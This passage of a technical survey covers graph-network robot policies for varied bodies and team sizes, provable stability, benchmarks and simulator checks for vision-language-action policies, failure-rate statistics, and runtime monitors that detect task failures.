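Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020), in *My Body is a Cage*, separated these explanations by keeping the shared weights and changing the graph's edges. They tested NerveNet and Shared Modular Policies (SMP), a similar method that passes messages from the ends of the limbs to the torso and back. Each method had to learn one policy for several simulated bodies at once. They compared the true skeleton with a star, in which every limb connects only to a central node, and a line, which joins the limbs in a chain unrelated to the body's structure.

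SMP did as well with the star as with the skeleton, but worse with the line. NerveNet did about equally well with all three, and marginally best with the star. Neither method seems to have relied on the skeleton.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the skeleton provides useful information but makes messages travel too far. Suppose a figure has a torso, two arms and two legs, and each limb has an upper and a lower part. A message from a forearm to a shin crosses four edges of the skeleton. If the same nine parts were connected in a star, it would cross at most two edges, and in a line it could cross as many as eight. At every step, a node compresses the message and everything else it has received into the same short list of numbers, which loses some of the information.

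Their own method, Amorpheus, removes these intermediate steps. It is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and it works like a GNN in which every limb is connected to every other. Limb i gives limb j the weight

weight(i, j) = exp( q(i)·k(j) / √d ) / Σ exp( q(i)·k(l) / √d )

where q and k are lists of d numbers that the network computes from each limb's data, and the sum runs over all limbs l. The weights for limb i add up to 1, and limb i receives the weighted average of the information from all the limbs. The weights change as the robot moves. In one walking robot, the other limbs gave an upper leg the most weight when it was close to the ground.

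Amorpheus learned faster than SMP and reached higher rewards on families of simulated walkers, humanoids and cheetahs. Each family consisted of versions of a full body with different limbs removed. Amorpheus also did better than SMP and NerveNet on a more varied set of five bodies, though the comparison with NerveNet is rougher because the two methods used different inputs and learning algorithms.

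The researchers then ran the trained policies on seven bodies that were not in the training set. The table gives the average reward over three training runs, with standard errors in brackets. The number in each body's name is how many parts it has.

| New body | Amorpheus | SMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 3 | 666 (134) | 176 (157) |
| Walker, 6 | 1,171 (833) | 729 (136) |
| Humanoid, 7 | 2,821 (1,340) | 2,158 (785) |
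| Humanoid, 8 | 2,717 (625) | 328 (126) |
| Cheetah, 3 | 475 (74) | 156 (33) |
| Cheetah, 5 | 3,418 (307) | 3,821 (302) |
| Cheetah, 6 | 5,082 (391) | 6,019 (507) |

Amorpheus has the higher average on five of the seven bodies, but its lead is more than twice the standard error on only three of them. All the new bodies were within the range of sizes in the training set. The walkers used in training, for example, had two, four, five and seven parts. The test therefore shows how well the policies control bodies with sizes between those used in training, but not whether they work on larger bodies.

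Long message paths seem to explain SMP's results better than NerveNet's. If distance were the main difficulty, connecting the limbs in a line should have hurt NerveNet too. A version of NerveNet with every limb connected to every other learned more slowly at first, probably because it had trouble telling the limbs apart once it had combined their messages. Amorpheus can give each limb a different weight, which may matter as much as the shorter paths. It also keeps some information about the body, because each limb's inputs include its type and its position relative to the torso.

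When one policy is trained on many bodies, the learning algorithm can also favour the simpler ones, as Gallien (2025) argues mathematically in *Beyond Fixed Morphologies*. NerveNet's algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), divides the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Moving this ratio beyond a limit, commonly 20% either way, does not improve the training objective further. The ratio is a product with one factor per joint, so the same small change at every joint moves it further on a body with more joints. If the average command for each joint shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, Gallien's formula gives 68% of actions within the limit for a robot with four joints, but only 38% for one with 16. Gallien proposes widening the limit in proportion to the square root of the number of joints. SMP and Amorpheus used a different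 algorithm, so this bias does not explain the difference between them.

### Teams of unfamiliar size

Each robot in a team can run a copy of the same policy, so adding a robot requires no new weights. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019) tested a policy trained with 10 robots on teams of 60. It also found that policies trained with 4 or 6 robots tended to do worse than those trained with 8, 10 or 12, even when tested on smaller teams. This may be because robots in a bigger team get in each other's way more often, which gives the policy more practice at the hard part of the task. Gelato, the video controller, similarly benefited from more training on slow connections.

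*Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated task in which a team of robots must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. The team's reward falls by each landmark's distance from the nearest robot and by 1 for each collision. The system, LEGO-MAPPO, combines a graph policy called LEGO with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. LEGO groups everything a robot can see by role, such as team-mate or landmark. Within each role, it connects all the objects and weights their messages much as Amorpheus does, then condenses the result into a fixed-length summary. The size of the policy's input therefore depends on the number of roles, not the number of robots.

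The researchers trained the policy with four robots and ran it on other team sizes without retraining. They did the same with SEGNN, an earlier graph network that also has rotation and reflection symmetry built in. The ordinary MAPPO network can't change size, so they trained a separate one for each team size. Rewards closer to zero are better. Only figures within a row are comparable, because larger teams have more landmarks to cover.

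| Robots | LEGO-MAPPO, trained with four | SEGNN, trained with four | Ordinary network, trained for each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10.6 | −47.9 | −9.2 |
| 3 | −23.8 | −148.2 | −43.4 |
| 4 | −44.0 | −84.3 | −135.0 |
| 5 | −79.8 | −282.9 | −216.3 |
| 6 | −114.6 | −859.2 | −378.0 |

With three, five and six robots, LEGO-MAPPO did better than networks trained for those team sizes. It did worse than copies of itself that started with four robots and then trained further at the new size. Without the extra training, the policy scored −113 with six robots, −171 with seven and −240 with eight, compared with −100, −145 and −151 with it. The scores without extra training were about 14% worse with six robots and 59% worse with eight, so the transfer became less effective as the team grew.

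SEGNN's score fell sharply on every larger team and even on the easier three-robot task. Wang and colleagues do not explain the decline. The cause may be the ambiguity between a sum and an average, as in the earlier traffic example, because each robot always had three team-mates in training. LEGO trained on the same team size, but its weights add up to 1, which keeps the combined message in a similar range when the team grows. After further training with six robots, SEGNN did much better, scoring −186, so its structure could represent a better policy for that team size.

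### Rotation and reflection

A team's task often doesn't depend on which way the scene faces, so if the whole scene turns by 90 degrees, the right actions turn by 90 degrees too. An ordinary network has no built-in guarantee of this and has to learn it from examples in many orientations.

LEGO builds the symmetry in by giving each robot its own coordinates. The robot's position is the origin, one axis points in its direction of travel, and the other points to whichever side has the centre of the objects it can see. Suppose a robot is moving north, with a landmark three metres ahead and one metre to the right, and most of the other objects are also on the right. The landmark's coordinates are (3, 1). They stay (3, 1) if the scene turns so that the robot is moving east, or if a reflection moves everything from the right to the left. The policy receives the same numbers in each case and chooses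 the same action in the robot's coordinates, which the system converts back to the room's coordinates:

a = R · π( Rᵀ(p_j − p_i), Rᵀv_j, … )

Here p_i is the robot's position, p_j and v_j are the position and velocity of another object, and R is the matrix whose columns are the robot's two axes. One training example therefore covers all its rotated, reflected and shifted copies.

Wang and colleagues tested this by starting the robots on the left side of the area in training and elsewhere in the test. LEGO-MAPPO scored −21.4 from the left, −20.2 from the right and −22.0 from random positions, while the ordinary network scored −50.7, −72.7 and −70.9. The right-hand test mirrored the training conditions, so a policy with this symmetry should do equally well there by design. The random positions are a better test because they include arrangements that are not simple copies of the training ones.

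A network with the local coordinates but no graph also kept nearly the same score from all three starts, though that score was about −40. The symmetry alone can therefore explain the robustness to new positions, but SEGNN's results show that it doesn't solve the problem of team size. A version of LEGO with the graph but without the local coordinates did poorly on the three-robot task, so the graph alone wasn't enough either.

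LEGO loses the symmetry when a robot is stationary, because the robot has no direction of travel and LEGO uses a fixed axis of the room instead. The task itself must also be symmetric. In a steady north wind, flying north and flying east require different commands, and a policy that receives the same inputs for both can't distinguish them.

### Messages between real robots

Designers of graph policies for teams usually train them in simulators where every message arrives instantly and all the robots act at the same moment. Real robots act at slightly different times, and their radio messages can arrive late or not at all. Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, built a system to study these effects on five wheeled robots. The robots start in a cross formation, drive through a narrow gap and regroup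 on the other side. The system can run the same policy in four ways:

1. One computer chooses all the robots' actions together.
2. The same computer runs a separate copy of the policy for each robot, and the copies act at different times.
3. Each robot runs its own copy, and the messages pass through a central wireless router.
4. Each robot runs its own copy and sends messages directly to the others.

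A drop in performance between the first two arrangements would come from the robots acting out of step, and a drop between the last two would come from the type of radio network.

The team measured the radio links separately, using five small computers placed 2 to 10 metres apart. With the default settings and 200 messages a second, only 44% of messages arrived. These settings send a separate copy to each recipient, so one round of messages among five robots takes 20 transmissions. Transmissions sent at the same moment destroy each other, and the radios resend them, which adds to the traffic. Even at 20 messages a second, some delays were longer than the time between the policy's decisions.

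The best settings broadcast each message once to all the robots and limited repeats. About 84% of messages then arrived within 20 milliseconds, and the rest were lost. If losses are independent, a robot receives all four of its team-mates' messages on time in about half the rounds. A missing message removes a term from the sum in message passing, so the policy may act as though that team-mate were absent. A late message gives a position the team-mate has already left, which is the same kind of error as in the delayed-correction example.

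Blumenkamp and colleagues report that the policy worked on the real robots with direct radio links, so this task could tolerate some delay and loss. The result doesn't show how much a policy can tolerate in general, and more robots would compete for the same radio channel. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* proposes GNNs designed for delayed messages as a possible remedy. An external system supplied the robots' positions over another network, so only the decisions and the messages were fully decentralised.

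Wang and colleagues tested the loss of a whole robot. They trained a LEGO policy in simulation and ran it on small Crazyflie drones, with two pursuers chasing one evader around two obstacles. They disabled one pursuer partway through each trial. In the three flights they show, the other kept chasing but switched from blocking the evader's path to pursuing it directly. They give no capture rates, and they made the test safer than the simulation by using narrower obstacles and flying the pursuers and the evader at different heights. LEGO acts on what each robot observes, not on messages from its team-mates, so the flights provide little evidence about radio loss.

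### Stability by construction

The tests on real robots covered only a few patterns of communication. Cao and Furieri (2025), in *Distributed Control of Network Systems*, instead designed a graph policy that provably can't destabilise the system, whichever links are working. The command u at time t has two parts:

u(t) = u_base(t) + |M(t)| · D(t), with |D(t)| ≤ 1

The base command u_base comes from a simple conventional controller that already keeps the system stable. The learned part has a size |M| and a direction D. One GNN computes the direction from the robots' states and can respond to them freely. Another GNN, followed by a memory that fades over time, computes the size from the disturbances alone. A disturbance is the difference between the measured state and the state a model of the system predicted. The initial distance from the target also counts as a disturbance.

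If the disturbances die away, the size of the learned command must also shrink to zero, whatever the direction network does. Suppose a single robot's distance from its target is 8, the base controller halves the distance at every step, and the learned command can be at most 4 on the first step, 2 on the next, then 1 and so on. With the base controller alone, the distance runs 8, 4, 2, 1. A policy that always pushes the wrong way gives 8, 8, 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5, so the robot still reaches its target, but more slowly. A good policy pushes the right way on the first step and reaches the target in that step. The robot is stable in all three cases, so training is needed only to make it fast.

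Losing a communication link changes the GNNs' outputs, but the size of the command stays limited, so the guarantee holds for any pattern of links and any finite weights. In simulations with one to ten robots, untrained policies with this construction brought the system to rest, but an untrained ordinary GNN did not. After training, the robots kept oscillating around their targets under the ordinary GNN and settled under the new policy.

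The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The system must already be stable, or a simple local controller must be able to stabilise it.
- The controller needs a model that predicts the next state, so that it can work out the disturbances. Cao and Furieri prove robustness to changes in the policy's weights and links, but not to errors in this model. If the model is wrong, the robot's own commands affect the calculated disturbances, and the learned part can feed back on itself.
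- The disturbances must have a finite total over all time, which excludes a steady wind or constant sensor noise.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet when moving from simulation to a real robot, because the sim-to-real gap is itself an error in the model.

Stability also doesn't guarantee good performance. The states of a stable team of robots stay bounded and settle once the disturbances fade, but the robots can still collide on the way to their final positions. In the experiments, the base controller drives each robot towards its own target without regard to the others, so collision avoidance depends on the learned part, and the stability proof doesn't guarantee it.

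The evidence on performance comes from a simulated navigation task, in which Cao and Furieri trained policies with five robots and tested them with up to ten. With the new construction, the reward per robot fell from 54.8 with five robots to 50.3 with ten, compared with a fall from 40.7 to 35.2 for the ordinary GNN. But the ordinary GNN also lacked the base controller, which already steers each robot to its target. The published comparison doesn't include the base controller alone, so it is unclear how much of the higher reward comes from the new construction.

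## Testing general-purpose robot policies before deployment

Cao and Furieri could prove stability because they had a mathematical model of their robots. Nobody has such a model for a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects, so developers of general-purpose robots have to rely on tests.

Many of these robots run a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and returns movements for a robot arm. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots, usually by behaviour cloning. Some policies, such as OpenVLA, produce each movement as a series of symbols, much as a language model produces words. Others, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, generate continuous movements by a method related to diffusion.

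A VLA policy can attempt many tasks in rooms that were not in its training data, which makes it useful but hard to test. Twenty rooms, 50 objects, ten camera positions, ten lighting conditions and five wordings of the instruction make 500,000 combinations. At six minutes per trial, the pace of Kadian and colleagues' navigation experiments, one robot would need more than five years to try each combination once.

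### Changing the camera, the light or the wording

Developers often report results on LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects start in slightly different positions. A policy can therefore score over 90% by repeating movements it has memorised.

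Perturbation benchmarks change the test conditions and measure how far a policy's success rate falls. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven conditions in LIBERO and tested ten policies. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for four of them.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
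| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Fei and colleagues move the external camera to as much as twice its normal distance, or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Some of these camera changes are large, although they describe their changes as modest. They leave the wrist camera in place, which probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT did so much better with a wrist camera than without one.

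Rewording an instruction may have little effect because the policy ignores the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy often carried out the original task. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, a policy that ignores the instruction fits the data as well as one that follows it.

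Zhou and colleagues found the same behavior in OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed on the empty space. Success fell from over 90% to near zero when objects moved far enough or the task changed, although π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects. Success fell much less in the object layout tests in LIBERO-Plus, partly because some of those tests only add objects to the scene. The size of the drop depends heavily on which changes the test designers choose and how large they make them.

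Changing two conditions at once can also reduce success more than their separate effects would predict. Suppose a new camera position leaves a policy with 60% of its usual successes and a new starting pose leaves it with 50%. If the two effects were independent, 30% would remain under both. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each pair of conditions and found fewer successes than independence predicts. Tests that change one condition at a time therefore tend to overestimate performance when several conditions change at once.

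### Progress since 2025

Training on varied conditions helps, as it did for OpenAI's robot hand. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings that included changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. These gains don't show how the policy would handle kinds of change that weren't in its training.

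Newer policies do better even without such training. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO trials and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus trials. It did worst when the starting pose (60.77%) or camera viewpoint (65.67%) changed. One possible reason is that many policies express movements in fixed coordinates, so the same reach towards a cup requires different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead uses coordinates that depend on what the robot observes, much as LEGO does for robot teams, and reports its largest gains on these two kinds of change.

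A policy can have a good total score and still have a serious weakness. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of 14 on LIBERO-Plus but succeeded in only 9.8% of trials with a moved camera. That may not matter in a factory that bolts its cameras in place, but it would make the policy unsuitable for a robot whose owner sets up the camera.

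Totals also depend on how many tests of each kind the benchmark contains. *DIVA* (2026) lists 10,030 variants, from 1,076 for backgrounds to 1,601 for image noise. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a total of 87.8%, with 60.9% for camera viewpoints and 58.4% for object layouts. With the counts in *DIVA*, the category scores in *ΔWAM* would give a total of at most 83.4%, even if the score for image noise were perfect. *ΔWAM* may have used a different mix of tests, or one of its figures may be wrong. A high score under normal conditions can also be mistaken for robustness, so *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each policy against its own result under those conditions.

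### Blind comparisons at seven universities

Perturbation benchmarks like these run in simulation. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, compared seven policies on real robots at seven universities, all with the same model of arm and gripper. Each comparison had four steps:

1. A central server picked two policies at random and did not reveal which they were.
2. The evaluator chose a task and arranged the scene.
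3. Both policies attempted the task, one after the other, from closely matched starting conditions.
4. The evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 100, named the better policy and explained the choice.

A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every policy an ability θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

If A's ability is higher by 1, the evaluator should prefer A 73% of the time. The basic model ignores task difficulty, although a hard task that both policies fail provides little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added estimates of task difficulty and of each policy's strengths on different kinds of task.

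After 612 comparisons, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched the ranking from all the attempts better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check favours RoboArena because its own evaluators chose the tasks used for the full ranking. Still, about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

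An operator can't use a ranking of this kind to predict how often a policy will fail. Adding 1 to every policy's θ changes none of the predicted preferences, so the best policy could succeed 95% of the time or 30%. The meaning of the average score also depends on which tasks the evaluators chose. Puffer's randomised trial avoided that problem by measuring the service that viewers used, but a robot that might break things needs some testing before it reaches customers.

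### Checking simulators against real trials

Simulators can run far more trials than physical robots, but the results are useful only if they agree with reality. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER for policies trained on real robots. They wanted simulation to rank policies in the same order as tests on the robot, rather than reproduce each policy's exact success rate. They reported a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over about 1,500 trials.

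Later tests were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's results matched those on real robots well for some policies and tasks but not others. One policy did very poorly in simulation at putting a toy aubergine in a sink but usually succeeded on the real robot. SIMPLER pastes real photographs behind the simulated objects, which does not work for a wrist camera because the camera's view changes as the arm moves.

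Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, solved the camera problem by rebuilding the whole scene in 3D from a two- to five-minute video. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The team built copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, with a low of 0.81. On the LIBERO benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well and others poorly on the real robot.

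These correlations come from at most five policies. With five policies, a measured correlation of 0.9 in one scene is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.99. The agreement across six scenes makes a low true correlation unlikely, but it doesn't show that PolaRiS would rank a very different policy correctly.

PolaRiS also requires adjusting the policies before testing them. Small differences in lighting and shadows reduced the original policies' performance so much that they could not be ranked reliably. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy briefly on a mixture of real recordings and about 350 simulated ones from other scenes. In a separate experiment, a policy did as well with real images and simulated motion as on the real robot, but simulated images with real motion lowered its performance by about 25%. For these tasks with rigid objects, the images were the main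 source of the gap between simulated and real performance.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) replaced the physics simulator with Veo, a video-generation model. The team trained Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The policy chooses a movement based on the generated images, Veo generates the next ones, and people judge whether the robot in the video succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of one policy.

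Veo ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks but predicted success rates that were too low. It also predicted which changes would do the most harm. For the best version, extra objects did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86. The eight versions shared the same basic design, so an error in Veo might well affect them all alike, which makes ranking easier than it was for SIMPLER in the *AutoEval* tests, where the policies differed more.

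### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement, and neither detects a simulator that underestimates every policy. Let R(i) be the real success rate of policy i and S(i) its simulated rate, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (R(i) − R̄)(S(i) − S̄) / √( Σ (R(i) − R̄)² · Σ (S(i) − S̄)² )

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates equals 1 whenever the simulated rates lie on a rising straight line against the real ones, even if they are all far too low. Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator misorders policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator misorders with it, or zero if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all the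 policies, so swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates adds little to it.

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 40%.

| Simulated rates | r | MMRV | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 35%, 20% | 1.00 | 0 | 25 points |
| 75%, 50%, 55% | 0.76 | 0.13 | 10 points |

The simulator in the top row is better for a developer choosing between the policies because it ranks them correctly. An operator who needs to know how often the best policy fails would do better with the other simulator, which predicts a failure rate of 25%, compared with a true rate of 20% and the top-row simulator's prediction of 50%.

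### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

A method called prediction-powered inference combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to estimate a success rate. The developer runs n scenes both on the robot and in the simulator, and a further N scenes in the simulator alone. With success counted as 1 and failure as 0, the estimate is

average of S over the N scenes + average of (R − S) over the n scenes

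If the policy succeeds in 78% of the simulated scenes, and in the paired scenes the real rate is 2 points higher than the simulated one, the estimate is 80%. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √( Var(S)/N + Var(R − S)/n )

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, so N can be large and the first term small. The second term depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes differ for the same scene. The table uses assumed values of 100 paired scenes, 83 real successes and 2,000 further simulated scenes.

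| Paired scenes with the same outcome | Succeeds only on the robot | Succeeds only in simulation | Margin of error | Real trials needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials only | – | – | ±7.4 points | 100 |
| 96 | 3 | 1 | ±4.3 points | About 300 |
| 90 | 8 | 2 | ±6.4 points | About 130 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | ±9.2 points | About 60 |

The correction removes the bias of the simulator in the last row, but the simulator still adds more noise than information. A refinement multiplies the simulated results by a weight estimated from the paired scenes. A weight of about 0.36 would shrink that row's margin to ±6.5 points.

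The method doesn't assume that the simulator is accurate, but it does require the paired scenes to be a random sample from the same population as the simulated ones. Pairs from one tidy laboratory can't correct simulations of cluttered homes. The policy must be the same in both settings, and developers must not have tuned the simulator on the pairs they use for the correction. The margin also relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when failures are rare. If 20 paired trials all succeed both on the robot and in simulation, the measured disagreement is zero and the formula treats the correction as exact, though 20 trials are far too few to establish that.

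### Trials without a failure

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. The limit is about 14% for 20 trials, the number that each policy had per real scene in the PolaRiS study, about 1% for 300 trials, and about 0.1% for 3,000. At six minutes per trial, 300 trials take 30 hours and 3,000 take 300 hours. Even at a 1% failure rate, a fleet of robots that attempts 1,000 tasks a day would average ten failures a day.

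These limits hold only if the trials are independent. If a developer runs ten trials in each of 30 homes, and whether the policy fails depends only on the home, the 300 trials provide no more information than 30 independent ones, and the limit is 9.5%. Testing several versions of a policy also weakens the guarantee. A policy that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 trials, so if a developer tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

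A failure rate measured in testing also applies to deployment only if the conditions are similar. ABot-M0 failed in about 3% of standard LIBERO trials and 34% of those with a changed camera viewpoint. If one deployment task in ten involved such a change, the overall failure rate would be about 6%, roughly double the standard result. Running more standard trials would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not detect this increase.

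### Searching for failures

Random trials are inefficient for finding rare failures, so engineers also search for them deliberately. In falsification, they write a safety requirement as a number that turns negative when the robot breaks the requirement, such as the distance between the gripper and a person's hand minus five centimetres. An optimisation program then varies the scene to make that number as low as possible. It uses the result of each trial to choose the next scene, even if the robot has not yet broken the requirement.

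Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A learning program chooses disturbances at every step, such as sensor errors or a person's movements, and earns a higher reward for causing a failure with more likely disturbances. Suppose a gripper drops a cup if its position errors over four steps add up to 4 centimetres, and the error at each step follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A single error of 4 centimetres would cause a drop, but so would four errors of 1 centimetre, which are about 400 times as likely. The search should therefore find the four small errors, which are also more useful to an engineer. Chen and colleagues' adversary for congestion controllers searched in a similar way, but it limited abrupt changes instead of using probabilities.

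A search for failures concentrates on dangerous conditions, so it finds failures more often than they would occur in service. Suppose a policy fails whenever it meets one kind of glare, and only then, and this glare occurs in 0.1% of real tasks. A thousand random trials would find about one failure, while a search that included the glare in half of its thousand trials would find 500. To recover the true rate, an engineer can weight each failure by the probability of its conditions in service divided by their probability in the search. Here the weight is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the 500 failures count as one in 1,000 trials, or 0.1%. In a real home, however, nobody knows the probability of each arrangement of objects well enough to calculate such weights. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that a policy is safe, since it may not have tested the conditions that cause them.

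The Gemini Robotics Team used Veo to look for unsafe behaviour in hazardous scenes, without an optimiser to guide the search. A language model helped select scenes with a dangerous object and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. The team created the scenes by editing images, so no robot had to go near a real hazard, and then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on a real robot. This check is important because Veo predicts too many failures on ordinary tasks, so some of the dangers it shows may not be real. Developers can use a confirmed failure to improve the policy or to identify a situation that a runtime monitor should recognise.

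## Detecting failure while a robot is working

Tests before deployment can estimate how often a policy will fail, but they can't predict which run will fail next. A runtime monitor checks each run as it happens. At every step, it computes a failure score from the robot's observations, the policy's internal numbers or the proposed actions. It raises an alarm when the score first passes a threshold, and a person or a fallback controller then takes over.

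A useful monitor has to raise the alarm early, recognise kinds of failure that nobody has recorded, and leave successful runs alone. These aims conflict, because a monitor that stops every run at the first step catches every failure but also interrupts every successful run. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't. A monitor that flags every run scores 0.5, as does one that flags no runs or flags them at random.

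A monitor's score can separate dangerous moments from safe ones very well and still cause too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple monitor on the internal activations of the OpenVLA policy. Within failed runs, the monitor scored steps shortly before the failure higher than other steps 97% of the time. But in runs with an unobstructed camera, where the policy succeeded 57% of the time, the monitor raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run.

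### Unfamiliar scenes and impending failures

Many monitors are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a new run differs from them. However, a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports a simulated test in which two mobile robots close a box. One of the detectors measured how far the policy's internal representation of the scene was from those recorded in successful runs.

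When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy still closed them in 41% of runs, and the detector flagged all of those successful runs. With familiar boxes, the policy failed in 9% of runs, and the detector missed three-quarters of those failures. The second result comes from few failures, but it illustrates how a robot can fail to close a box that looks just like the ones in its training data.

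### Distance from successful runs

Before it chooses an action, a policy's network converts the camera images into a list of numbers h, its internal features. The Mahalanobis distance compares these features with those from successful runs:

d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

μ is the average of the recorded features, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If only the first feature differs from its average by 0.5, the distance is 0.5. The same difference in only the second gives a distance of 5, because it is far outside that feature's usual range.

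This method treats successful runs as a single cloud around μ. If reaching for a cup and lifting it produce two separate clouds, μ may lie in the empty space between them. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the closest recorded examples, but it has to store and search them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector based on plain distances needed about 3 gigabytes of memory and 13 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.3 gigabytes and 0.4 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis version.

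Random network distillation replaces the stored examples with two small neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network f learns to reproduce the target's output on features from successful runs, and the score is the remaining error:

s(h) = ‖f(h) − g(h)‖

The target's outputs are arbitrary but fixed, so the predictor can learn to match them wherever it has data. Its error is usually larger on unfamiliar features because it was not trained on them. Researchers first used the method to reward reinforcement learners for exploring new situations. It needs no recorded failures, but like the distance methods, it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger.

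### Disagreement among sampled actions

A monitor can sample many actions from a diffusion policy, or a similar generative policy, for the same observation and check how much they differ. But a wide spread doesn't always mean the policy is uncertain.

Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle on either side, and the monitor draws 16 actions. In a good run, eight of them go 10 centimetres to the left and eight go 10 centimetres to the right. In a bad run, they are spread evenly between those limits, so some lead straight into the obstacle. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres in the good run and about 6 in the bad one, which is the wrong way round. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use entropy instead. They divide the range of each movement into bins and compute

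E = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of samples in each bin. With eight bins, the entropy is 0.69 in the good run and 2.08 in the bad one.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces STAC (Statistical measures of Temporal Action Consistency), which compares a policy's successive plans to detect failure. Suppose a policy plans 16 steps, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. STAC samples many versions of both plans, measures the statistical distance between the two sets over these shared steps, and adds up the distances over the run. The distance is large if the old plans went left and the new ones go right, but close to zero if both sets are split evenly between left and right.

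Römer and colleagues point out that STAC can also react to a normal decision. When the robot commits to going left, its plans change from an even split between left and right to all left, and the distance rises even though nothing has gone wrong.

### Sentinel

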